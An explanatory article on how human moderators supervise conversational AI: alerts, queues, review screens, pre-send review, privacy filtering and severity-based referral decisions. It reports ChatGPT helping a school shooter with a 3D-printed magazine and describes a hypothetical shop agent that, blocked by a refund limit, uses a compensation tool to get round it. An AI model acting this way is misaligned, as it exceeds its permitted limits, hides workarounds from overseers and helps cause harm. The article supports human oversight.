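# Tools for human moderators who supervise conversational AI: review, severity-ranked queues, handoff and live takeover

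## What moderators of conversational AI do

Conversational AI is software that answers people in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot; others handle customer complaints or coach patients through therapy exercises. Some of these systems are also *agents*, which take actions such as issuing a refund or running code. The companies that run these systems employ *moderators* to review conversations and act on them. The titles "reviewer", "supervisor" and "monitor" often refer to the same role.

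Moderators *review* a conversation by judging all or part of it against a written standard. They may have to decide whether a teenager's messages warrant a text to the parents, or whether a shop's bot has started promising refunds that the shop does not give. Users of a large chatbot write more than any staff could read, so software selects most of what moderators see.

### One message, from conversation to action

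Suppose a man who has been talking to ChatGPT at length about losing his job says that he has bought a rifle and that his old manager will not live to the weekend. OpenAI's response should roughly follow the process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its public account of how it deals with threats of violence.

ChatGPT answers him at once. No person reviews his message first, so the reply depends on the model's training and on filters that automatically block some forbidden replies. Meanwhile, *detectors* scan the text. OpenAI's include classifiers (models that sort content into categories, such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive files. The man's sentence is an easy case. In harder cases, each message looks harmless alone, but the pattern across a long conversation or several conversations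 is worrying. An investigator who spoke on OpenAI's forum in July 2026 described starting from weak signals of this kind, then using clustering, automated graders and agents to find patterns and decide what needs human review.

When a detector fires it produces an *alert*, a signal that a conversation may need a person. Users and colleagues can raise alerts too. Alerts wait in a queue, and a detector's risk score can help moderators decide which to open first. Better detectors also shorten the queue. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in the company's early internal results, the classifier found about as many abusive images as the existing system while sending 48 per cent fewer images to review. Kumari adds that flagged images were about twice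 as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because if the number of abusive images stays the same while the total falls to 52 per cent, the share that are abusive, called the detector's *precision*, rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

A conversation that sets off no alert never reaches the moderators' queue. Testers for Common Sense Media, an American media watchdog, posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Only a handful of alerts reached the accounts registered as the parents', according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before its parental controls were fully active. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*,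 a small trained team reviews each case before the company contacts parents. Even if the result stands, testers outside the company therefore cannot tell whether the detector missed these conversations or a moderator dismissed them.

Suppose the alert about the man gets through. A moderator reads the flagged message, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in his past behaviour. The moderator can then dismiss the alert, lower its priority, find a breach of policy, or *escalate* the case to someone with more authority or skill. OpenAI escalates only a limited subset of cases. Its investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are deliberately flexible because a user who intends violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the day.

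Most of the actions that follow involve only the company and the user. OpenAI closes the account, bans the same person's other accounts and considers an appeal if the user makes one. It decides separately whether to make a *referral*, which is a report to an outside body such as the police. A referral has a higher threshold and requires an imminent and credible risk to others. The case of the man with the rifle would probably meet it.

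The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, drew wide attention to the gap between those two decisions. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), OpenAI shut down an account in June 2025 on which a local teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had discussed scenarios of gun violence. It did not tell the police, although some employees urged it to. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people, and OpenAI found the second account only after the police had identified her. Nobody can know whether a referral to the police in June would have stopped her.

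OpenAI has since said that it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without the number of alerts, escalations and bans, readers cannot tell whether the threshold for a referral is high or low. The first six-monthly safety report should appear in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

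When a user is at risk of suicide, a notice can also go to a parent, or to a "trusted contact" whom an adult user has named in advance. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT will tell the user when a conversation goes to human review and that the contact may be notified. Some sanctions appear to need no moderator. Kumari reports that when OpenAI's systems flag an attempt to obtain sexual material involving children, ChatGPT removes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours.

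### Four jobs that people confuse

When a company tells its users that "people review conversations", it may mean any of four jobs. The path above applies to only one of them, checking conversations for danger or misuse.

Raters read a model's answers and judge their quality so that developers can evaluate or improve the model. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes one such operation, in which outside workers read anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A rater might notice a user in danger, but the purpose of the work is to evaluate the model, and an anonymised transcript makes it hard to reach that user.

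The supervisor of a customer-service AI looks for conversations that have gone wrong for the customer or the business. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes a tool for this job and lists fewer lost customers and new sales opportunities among its benefits. In that document, "high-risk" can mean that a customer is about to become frustrated, whereas a safety team would use the term for a threat to life. Two companies' counts of "high-risk conversations reviewed" may therefore not be comparable.

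Clinical moderators of a health chatbot judge whether an exchange is safe and suitable for the particular patient. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 studies from eleven countries and found that human oversight during use was limited and most protocols for referring a patient in crisis were underdeveloped. The recorded failures included missed suicidal thoughts. The makers of one product, Clare R, added a separate model that deliberately over-flags and sends the results to people, accepting more unnecessary reviews in order to miss fewer cases. The literature search ended in July 2025, and only one of the 21 studies described a real-world implementation, so practice in working clinics may be better or worse than these findings suggest.

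### How the work differs from moderating social media

The closest older occupation is social media moderation, which also deals with large volumes of material. LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports evidence that Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, gave to the Southport Inquiry, set up in Britain after a fatal attack on a children's dance workshop in 2024. He said YouTube removes so much hate speech each day that reporting every item to the police would be impractical. Chatbot companies also have to choose which few cases to pass on.

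Moderators of conversational AI have fewer people to help them find those cases. Anyone who watches a public video can complain about it; YouTube removed footage of one stabbing after the inquiry itself had flagged it. A chatbot conversation has no audience, so unless the user complains or shows it to someone, the company can find it only through its own detectors. Privacy also makes intervention harder to justify. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT interactions. It later introduced the notices to parents and trusted contacts, which let it act in such cases without calling the police.

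Moderators of conversational AI review their own company's product as well as what users say, while moderators on a video platform mostly judge what strangers have uploaded. A moderator who concludes that the bot behaved badly is therefore finding fault with their employer. The company can also change what the bot's side of the conversation says next, by retraining the model, adding a filter or having a person take over.

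Harm can come from either the user or the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. A model that rightly pointed to a suicide hotline at the first mention may, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. Van Rootselaar's chats show problems on both sides. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT praised the print quality when she uploaded a photograph of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, and some weeks later offered to help with its failing spring. A moderator who checked only whether she had broken the rules would have missed the model's failures. Her conduct called for a decision about a ban or a referral, while engineers needed to fix the model's behavior.

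### Before, during and after

The amount of work supervision takes depends heavily on when it happens. In *pre-send review*, a moderator approves or edits each AI message before the user sees it. A bad reply gets through only if the moderator misses it, but the user has to wait for every answer, and the moderator's work grows with every message. Suppose approval takes half a minute and a conversation has 20 AI replies. A moderator would then spend ten minutes on each conversation, and a service with 10,000 conversations a day would need about 1,670 hours of review daily, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts.

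Supervision during the conversation lets the AI reply immediately and brings in a person when an alert arrives, so users notice no delay unless somebody steps in. But the company needs people on duty whenever the service is running, and the delay now comes at a worse time, between the first sign of danger and the first human look at it. For notices to trusted contacts, OpenAI says it strives to complete the review in under one hour. Even a review that fast leaves a person in crisis time to exchange dozens of messages with a chatbot.

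The trusted-contact procedure combines two arrangements. ChatGPT's replies go out unchecked, but a trained person reviews the notice to the contact before it is sent. This seems a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, because the notice is rare, reveals something private to a third party, and cannot be taken back.

Reviewing conversations afterwards delays no one and costs the least of the three, since moderators can work through a sample in office hours. But by then the user has read the reply and may have acted on it, so the moderator can only affect later conversations, by issuing a ban, correcting a rule or reporting a fault to the developers.

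*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI agents that write software, cites a scheme in which the developer can set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it run or check the result afterwards. The first two happen before the agent has done much. For a chatbot, the equivalent is writing the system's instructions and limits, and a mistake in them will keep producing alerts for moderators to clear.

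### Supervisory control

Engineers had a theory of this kind of work long before chatbots existed. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined *supervisory control* as what people do to start, watch and adjust processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was thinking of machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Park and colleagues describe five stages in his framework. The supervisor *plans*, by learning what the system can do and setting goals and constraints; *teaches*, by turning the plan into instructions; *monitors* the system as it runs; *intervenes*, by revising the instructions or taking more direct control; and *learns* from the result. Revising the instructions returns the supervisor to teaching, and what the supervisor learns informs the next plan.

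Moderation tools fit this scheme fairly well. Rules about *severity*, meaning how bad a harm would be, belong to planning. Teaching covers the model's instructions and the thresholds at which detectors fire. The queue and the screen where a moderator reads a conversation are used for monitoring. Moderators intervene through *handoff*, which transfers responsibility for a conversation from the AI to a person, and *live takeover*, in which a person replaces the AI during the conversation. Appeals and missed cases can be used for learning if someone reports them to the people who write the rules.

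That proviso departs from Sheridan's original theory, in which the supervisor performs every stage of the loop. A chatbot company can give planning and teaching to one team and leave moderators with monitoring and part of intervening. The framework has also needed adjustment for other AI work. Park and colleagues derived seven stages for supervising coding agents from sessions with 19 experienced developers: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets, which means turning repeated guidance into material that the agent can reuse. Unlike a programmer, a moderator with a suicidal user in the queue cannot wait.

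In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosing the problem as a further function between monitoring and intervening. Moderators need this step too, because an alert gives them little more than a reason to look. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a chapter that likens supervisory control to working through "a talented assistant", says that the operator has to estimate the state of the system before deciding whether to step in. For a moderator, this means assessing a conversation that began without them and may be hundreds of messages long.

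## What a moderator needs to see

How well a moderator can assess a conversation depends on how much of it the company shows them and in what form. The company can ask them to review a single message, a whole conversation, an account's history or an agent's *trace*, the full record of what the agent did, including its calls to other software and the results.

### How much to read

A single message is quick to judge but often misleading. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his former girlfriend has blocked his number. Over the next hour he asks when night shifts usually end at the local hospital, which cafés near its east entrance open before seven, and how to word a friendly text from a new phone. A moderator who saw only one of these messages would reasonably dismiss it, but anyone who read them all in order would suspect that he means to wait for her outside the hospital.

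Moderators need to follow the conversation even when nobody is in danger. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in British schools in which qualified teachers checked every message that an AI maths tutor drafted. Pacing was the most common reason for changing a draft, accounting for 44.3 per cent of the edits. The model often kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood the problem and wanted to move on. Each question was sound teaching by itself, so a teacher had to be following the conversation to see that the pupil no longer needed it.

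If the man in the first example put each question in a new chat, a moderator who read any one conversation in full would see nothing wrong. Reviewing the account's history would catch him. History is useful for more than catching misuse. One tutor in the trial regretted that the model could not greet a pupil she had already helped twice, because its instructions contained nothing about past sessions. But an account's history covers only that account, and a banned user can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did.

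Even a complete transcript may not show what an agent did wrong. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a £40 refund on a kettle. The agent apologises and promises the money by Friday, and she thanks it. The trace shows that the refund tool rejected the request because the 30-day limit had passed, and that the agent then called a tool meant for late-delivery compensation, which has no time limit. The customer has no reason to complain, so the shop will probably learn of the workaround only if somebody reads the tool calls.

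Larger units take longer to review. A conversation of 200 messages averaging 100 words runs to 20,000 words, which would take 83 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Few moderators have that long, so they have to start with the message that set off the alert and read outward from there. Most of the review screen exists to help them decide where to look and when to stop.

### The review screen

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "clinician cockpit" that Google researchers built for doctors who oversee AMIE, the company's experimental diagnostic chatbot. The researchers first interviewed ten physicians and asked them to design their ideal screen. The cockpit has the patient's main complaint across the top, the transcript on the left, a machine-written case note in the middle and a draft message to the patient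 on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the draft, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. A safety moderator's screen also needs highlighted passages, earlier alerts, the policy text, a field for reasons and an audit log.

A moderator needs the transcript to judge a remark in context. For example, a novelist's murder scene looks very different to a moderator who has seen the three chapters before it. But when a transcript is long, a moderator may scroll to the bottom without reading it all and still believe they have read it.

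In a long conversation, highlighting takes the moderator straight to the passages that triggered the alert, but it marks only what the detector detected. In the hospital example, it might mark the line about the blocked number, which is sad but harmless, and miss the question about night shifts. A moderator who read only the highlighted line would close the alert. It helps to show a few messages on either side, along with the reason for the alert. A reason such as "possible stalking, pattern across six messages" prompts the moderator to look for the other five.

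A machine-written summary saves the most time and carries the most risk, though it need not be worse than a colleague's. Vedadi and colleagues reported that AMIE's rate of *confabulation*, meaning details that the model got wrong or made up, was 12.5 per cent. Among clinicians who interviewed the same simulated patients, the rate of misremembered details was 21 per cent for early-career doctors and 14.3 per cent for nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

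A summary that omits an important fact can be easy to trust. AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note treated an inflamed gallbladder as a less likely diagnosis, which was reasonable given the facts in the note. Readers can search the transcript for a symptom they doubt, but nothing in the note would prompt them to look for one it omits. Moderators face the same problem even when a summary contains no false statements. "User is upset about a break-up and asks for local information" accurately describes the man at the hospital, but it would probably get his alert dismissed.

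Vedadi and colleagues report that the doctors using the cockpit consistently corrected the confabulations. These doctors had the transcript beside the note, and the researchers had told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Busier doctors may not have time to check for errors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 real patients before urgent-care appointments in Boston, and sent each patient's doctor the transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had no chance to review either document before the appointment. Doctors did not return about four in ten surveys, so the true share could be higher or lower.

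The cockpit's note follows the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), which offers some protection. The first two parts record what the patient reported and what somebody measured, and the last two contain the writer's inferences. A moderation summary could similarly separate what the user and the model wrote from any guess about the user's intentions, and link each sentence to the lines it came from. Moderators could then spot invented details quickly, but the links would help less with omissions, which is a good reason to have moderators read the highlighted passages before they open the summary.

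Seeing a user's earlier alerts keeps a moderator from treating a fourth warning as the first, but it can also bias the decision. If two colleagues dismissed similar alerts last month, the moderator will be inclined to do the same, and a previous ban can make an innocent question look sinister. One remedy is to show the dates and subjects of past alerts immediately but reveal the outcomes only after the moderator has recorded a first opinion.

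With the policy text on the screen, moderators do not have to remember the rules, but they will still sometimes disagree about how to apply them. While developing their system, Vedadi and colleagues had three raters label 1,309 turns of AI dialogue for whether each contained individual medical advice. The raters agreed 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements depended on context. Policies also change. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says a contractor who rates ChatGPT's replies complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The screen should therefore show the version in force when the conversation took place, or a moderator may penalise a user under a rule that did not yet exist.

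Decision buttons make outcomes countable, but they also limit what a moderator can do. Doctors using the cockpit said in interviews that it gave them too few ways to escalate a patient's care or contact the patient directly. The researchers accept that some doctors might have decided differently with other controls. A moderator who can only choose "dismiss" or "ban" will sometimes ban a person they would rather have asked a question. The choices should include "I need to see more" so that an uncertain moderator doesn't have to guess.

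The reasons field lets a colleague check the decision later and lets the company answer an appeal. Under time pressure, moderators fill such fields with stock phrases or pick the first item on a menu. Asking them which message decided the case is quick, and the answer is harder to fake.

Finally, the *audit log* records who did what and when. In the tutoring trial, the platform stored every AI draft, the tutor's action and the message that went out, so the LearnLM Team could later count the edits and sort them by purpose. Without the original drafts, nobody could have separated the model's mistakes from the tutors'. A moderation log should also keep the summary exactly as the moderator saw it. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a bad decision may blame the moderator for the software's error. Unless the log also records how long each message was open, an approval after two seconds leaves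 the same entry as one after two minutes, which makes the log poor evidence of care.

### Review before the user sees the message

The LearnLM trial tested pre-send review on real users. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Some pupils received only pre-written hints. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, one of 17 tutors opened a chat. The platform randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages or to supervise LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Tutors were to revise each message until they would be satisfied to send it as their own.

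The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4 per cent with drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove or swap an emoji. Half of all edits altered 59 characters or fewer. Tone was the next most common reason for editing after pacing, at 19.5 per cent. One tutor thought the model's emojis seemed fake and that pupils noticed.

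The team reports no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. The true error rate may be higher because, as the team describes the check, tutors rechecked only the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. Any wrong explanation that a tutor had approved without noticing the error would be among the other 2,691 drafts and counted as a success.

Pupils did about as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor. After the chat, 93.0 per cent of them corrected their mistake on the next attempt, compared with 91.2 per cent of those with a human tutor. On the first question of the following topic, 66.2 per cent of the LearnLM group answered correctly, compared with 60.7 per cent, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. No pupil used LearnLM unsupervised, so the contribution of the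 tutors' corrections is unknown. The team could not measure how much time supervision took because tutors switched between supervising and teaching within the same lesson.

Google's cockpit study did measure time, and doctors had much less to approve. AMIE interviewed each patient by itself and was instructed not to give individual medical advice. A second AI agent checked every reply for such advice before it went out. A doctor then reviewed the case note and the message containing the diagnosis and next steps. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The 20 reviewing doctors did not know whether AMIE or a human clinician had done the interview.

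Reviewing an AMIE case took a doctor about 40 per cent less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. The doctors sent AMIE's message in 93.3 per cent of scenarios, but this includes messages they edited first, so it cannot be compared with the 74.4 per cent in the tutoring trial. A closer equivalent is the 55 per cent of scenarios in which the doctors saw no clinically significant reason to change the message.

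Independent physicians in the study judged the diagnoses before and after the reviewing doctors edited them. The edits improved the diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups of doctors had different purposes, such as billing or communicating with the patient, and that old rules of thumb about good notes may not suit machine-written ones. They may be right, and 60 scenarios are too few to show how often a reviewer would prevent a rare disaster. Still, a company that counts human edits as proof of safety should first check whether those edits improve the messages.

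In other health chatbots, a clinician supervises the conversation without holding back every reply. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or stop the chat. Clinicians supervised all the responses of Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, and could take up an escalated conversation within minutes. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that a separate model screened messages to Therabot for signs of a crisis. These arrangements give patients faster replies, but a patient can receive a wrong answer before a clinician reviews it.

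At the Boston clinic, a physician watched every chat live over a shared screen, ready to interrupt if the patient seemed at risk or AMIE was about to cause harm. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped. The physician spoke to the patient on three occasions, once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and Brodeur and colleagues had excluded emergencies and mental-health complaints. Constant watching is also hard to justify outside a trial, because it occupies a physician throughout a conversation that was meant to save doctors' time.

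### Project Lily

Everyone in the school and clinic trials had given informed consent, but users of a general chatbot usually have only a settings page. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to show how OpenAI's rating operation works. Rating is a different job from safety review, but it raises the same privacy problem because strangers read things that users thought they were telling only a machine.

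Contractors may see a whole conversation, but not the username. A "user memories summary" above the conversation describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and sometimes where they may live. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractor writes a summary of what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates each from one to seven. Writing that summary by hand is slow, but it is hard to do without reading the conversation, so it guards against the skimming that a ready-made summary encourages.

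The memories summary is harder to defend. It could plausibly help if ChatGPT used those memories to write the reply, because a rater who cannot see them may mark a good answer as strange. For example, a recipe without nuts makes more sense if the rater knows the user has a nut allergy. It is less clear why a rater would need to know where the user lives, unless the question depends on it.

OpenAI told 404 Media, the news site that published Cox's report, that a model called Privacy Filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. It conceded that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. Someone who writes that she is the only midwife on a small island has given no name or address, but her neighbours would recognise her. In some of the conversations, the user asked ChatGPT to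 keep them secret.

In its announcement, OpenAI reports that on a standard test set the filter found 98 per cent of the personal information, and that 94 per cent of what it marked was correct. It also writes that the filter is "not an anonymization tool". Small error rates add up over a long chat. If the filter catches each identifying detail with a probability of 0.98, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 details gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The real figure for Project Lily may be higher or lower, since OpenAI uses an adapted version internally and real chats differ from test data.

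404 Media also asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a help page that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, though in a place where few users would look. The setting that makes chats eligible for review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and educational customers. Turning it off does not withdraw chats that OpenAI has already collected.

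Other companies also use human readers. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic reviews chats from users who opt in, after removing account identifiers, and that Google's Gemini includes a line about human review. Constantin also cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice. The court held that a company must inform people before it passes their data to anyone else, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On that reading, even a perfect privacy filter would not excuse OpenAI from telling European users about its contractors. But the case concerned a different organisation and did not decide whether OpenAI's help page gives enough notice.

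Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. People who share this much probably don't expect a human to read it. A worker on Project Lily told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

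### Context for the moderator, privacy for the user

A safety moderator often needs the details that a privacy filter removes. In the hospital example, the moderator has to know whether the woman who blocked the man is the woman whose shift he is asking about. OpenAI's filter covers eight categories, including private names, addresses and dates. In the company's published example, it replaces each detail with the name of its category. If the man gave a name in both places, each name becomes "private person", and the moderator can no longer see the link between them that was the reason to worry.

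Consistent pseudonyms would keep that link. If the software replaced the woman's name with "Person A" wherever it occurred, the moderator could follow the story without learning who she is. According to the filter's technical documentation (OpenAI, 2026), the surrounding system decides whether to mask, remove or pseudonymise what the filter finds, so a company could use pseudonyms with the existing model. Replacing names would not help with the midwife, whose job and island together identify her.

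Developers can also set the filter to remove more or less, but OpenAI warns in its model card that in sensitive fields such as medicine and law, missed details can expose people, while excess redaction can remove context that reviewers need. The filter is also more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data. In the Boston study, a hospital employee instead removed the identifying details from every transcript by hand, and a second person checked the result before the transcripts went to Google. Manual removal is feasible for 100 conversations but not for the millions that a large chatbot handles.

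With *staged access*, different people see different amounts of information, or one person sees more as the case becomes more serious. In the Boston study, for example, the supervising physician watched the patient's whole chat live, while Google's analysts received only the stripped transcripts. At a chatbot company, the first moderator could see a redacted excerpt, open the full conversation if the excerpt justified it, and learn the user's identity only when somebody had to contact a parent or the police.

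The user can also control the first stage. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) gave Romanian students a chatbot to use between group counselling sessions. They counted the conversations "shared with the therapist" separately from the total, which suggests that conversations were shared one at a time. This suits a student who wants help with an exercise, but it would be a poor way to find someone in danger, who may share nothing. Because the study excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, its clean safety record does not show whether user-controlled sharing would identify people at risk.

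A weakness of staged access, even when the company controls it, is that the first moderator has the least information when deciding whether to look further. If each message is harmless on its own, the excerpt gives them no reason to, so they would miss the man outside the hospital. To catch him, the detector has to be able to open the wider view when it finds a pattern across messages. Moderators also need to be able to open it themselves, without waiting for permission, when a life may be at risk.

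That freedom is easier to accept if the company logs it. *Logged access* means recording who opened which conversation, how much of it they opened and the reason they gave. A moderator who looks up a former partner would then leave evidence. Because logging hides nothing, moderators lose no context, but a stranger can still read the user's conversation. Logging also works only if somebody checks the log and can act on what they find, including when the moderator is an outside contractor. It is still unknown how well logging deters snooping on chatbot conversations. The tutoring platform logged what tutors did with each draft, but the trial did not test whether logging changed their behaviour.

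## How severity is judged

Once moderators have read enough of a conversation to judge how serious it is, they must record that judgment. They usually use a *severity tag*, a label such as "high" or "critical" that sets how soon a person must look at the case. Software can assign the first tag when the alert arrives, and a moderator can change it after reading. The name is misleading because a case's urgency depends on more than how bad the harm would be.

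### Five judgments behind one tag

Three alerts might reach a moderator at the same time. A novelist has pasted in a chapter where a bomb destroys a railway station. A girl has told a homework chatbot that she won't need her ticket for Saturday's concert after all, and that her sister can have her guitar. A shop's agent has started paying every refund twice.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if the feared event happened. A real bomb in a station could kill hundreds, the girl may be thinking of suicide, and the shop is only losing money. Moderators also need the *likelihood* that the event will happen, because severity alone would put the novelist's chapter first, although nobody is going to bomb the station. The likelihood is close to zero for the novelist, perhaps a few per cent for the girl and 100 per cent for the refunds. *Imminence* is how soon the event would happen. The girl's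 remark suggests some time before Saturday, and the refunds are going out now.

The *detector's confidence* is a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to belong to a category such as "violence". The novelist's chapter might correctly score 0.99 because it is violent, but that score is almost no evidence of whether the novelist owns explosives. The girl's message might score only 0.15, since people give away guitars for many reasons, and a queue sorted by score would put her last.

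*Priority* is the order in which moderators should take cases. It depends on the other judgments and on what a moderator could still do. The girl should come first. The refunds should come next, because somebody can stop the agent in a minute and every minute of delay costs the shop money. If an ambulance crew were already with the girl, her case would be just as severe, but a moderator could do little to help and the refunds could go first.

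A tool that stores only the tag loses most of this. When one moderator marks the girl's case "high" and another marks it "medium", they may disagree about the chance that she means to hurt herself, or only one of them may have noticed that the concert is on Saturday. Separate fields would show why their ratings differ. They would also let a moderator who learns a date update the imminence without changing the other fields. Filling in five fields for every alert would be slow, though. A reasonable compromise is to have moderators rate severity, likelihood and imminence on short scales and let software calculate the priority. The tool can hide the detector's score until they have finished, so that a score of 0.99 does not sway them.

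### A four-level scale

OpenAI does not list its structured risk criteria in its public account. The scale below is an invented example for a general chatbot, not any company's policy.

| Tag | Example conversation | First look by a person | What the moderator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, critical | A man writes that he is outside his former wife's flat with a knife. | Within 5 minutes | Refer the case to the police at once and tell a manager afterwards |
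| 3, high | Over a week, a user describes wanting to shoot people at his old workplace but gives no date. | Within 1 hour | Suspend the account and escalate to an investigator, who may make a referral |
| 2, medium | A user keeps asking about a neighbour's daily movements and will not say why. | Within 1 day | Read the account's history, then warn the user or restrict the account |
| 1, low | A novelist's bombing scene sets off the violence detector. | Within 1 week | Dismiss the alert and report the false alarm to the detector's developers |

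The top two levels, critical and high, both involve possible deaths and differ mainly in how imminent the danger is. In a critical case, a moderator can call the police without consulting a manager, because finding one could take too long. In a high case, there is time for a second opinion, which is worth getting because the decision could send police to someone's home.

The time limits set only how soon a moderator must first look at a case. They help little when the threatened harm would be terrible but is fairly unlikely and has no date. A moderator can open such a case within the hour and still not know whether to call the police. That decision depends on how probable the harm must be before acting is better than waiting.

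### The threshold for acting

A short calculation gives a starting point. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real threat. If the moderator acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because acting is a mistake only when the threat is false. If the moderator does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

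p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 200 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. At that probability, one in every 201 cases is real. Acting on all of them prevents one miss but produces 200 false alarms, which together are as bad as that miss.

This assumes that acting always prevents the harm, but a call to the police may achieve nothing. If a referral prevents an attack with probability e, the expected gain from acting falls to p × e × M and the threshold becomes F / (F + eM). If e is one in four and F and M are unchanged, the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

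F also depends on which action the moderator takes. Reading a whole conversation takes a few minutes and intrudes on the user's privacy, while a police visit can harm the user far more. If a miss is 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary review, a probability of 0.01 per cent is enough to justify the review. A company therefore needs a separate threshold for each action, and it can reasonably ban someone it would not report.

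Moderators can use milder actions for cases that fall short of a referral. OpenAI has recently added several, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

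The weak point of the calculation is p, the probability that a user will attack. Few people who talk to a chatbot about killing go on to kill, so companies have little data for estimating p, and no moderator can reliably tell a 0.3 per cent risk from a 0.7 per cent one. The formula is more useful for writing policy than for judging individual cases. For example, it shows that a company is being inconsistent if it describes a missed attack as hundreds of times worse than a wrongful report but refers only users it thinks will probably attack.

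### Costs that fall on different people

A deeper objection to the formula is that it adds up harms to different people. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy can weigh an unnecessary operation against a missed cancer because she would suffer either one. When a company reports the 200 harmless users, they get the police visits without being asked whether they accept the trade-off, while the benefit goes to strangers whom some other user might have attacked.

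One reply is that anyone could be the victim of an attack, so people who did not know whether they would be attacked or wrongly reported might agree to the rule in advance. That argument has some force, but people who write violent fiction or confide in a chatbot about disturbing thoughts are much more likely than others to be wrongly reported. Even if the ratio of 200 to 1 is right overall, it seems fair to limit how much any one harmless person can suffer, for example by asking the police for a welfare check and by giving wrongly reported users a way to clear their names.

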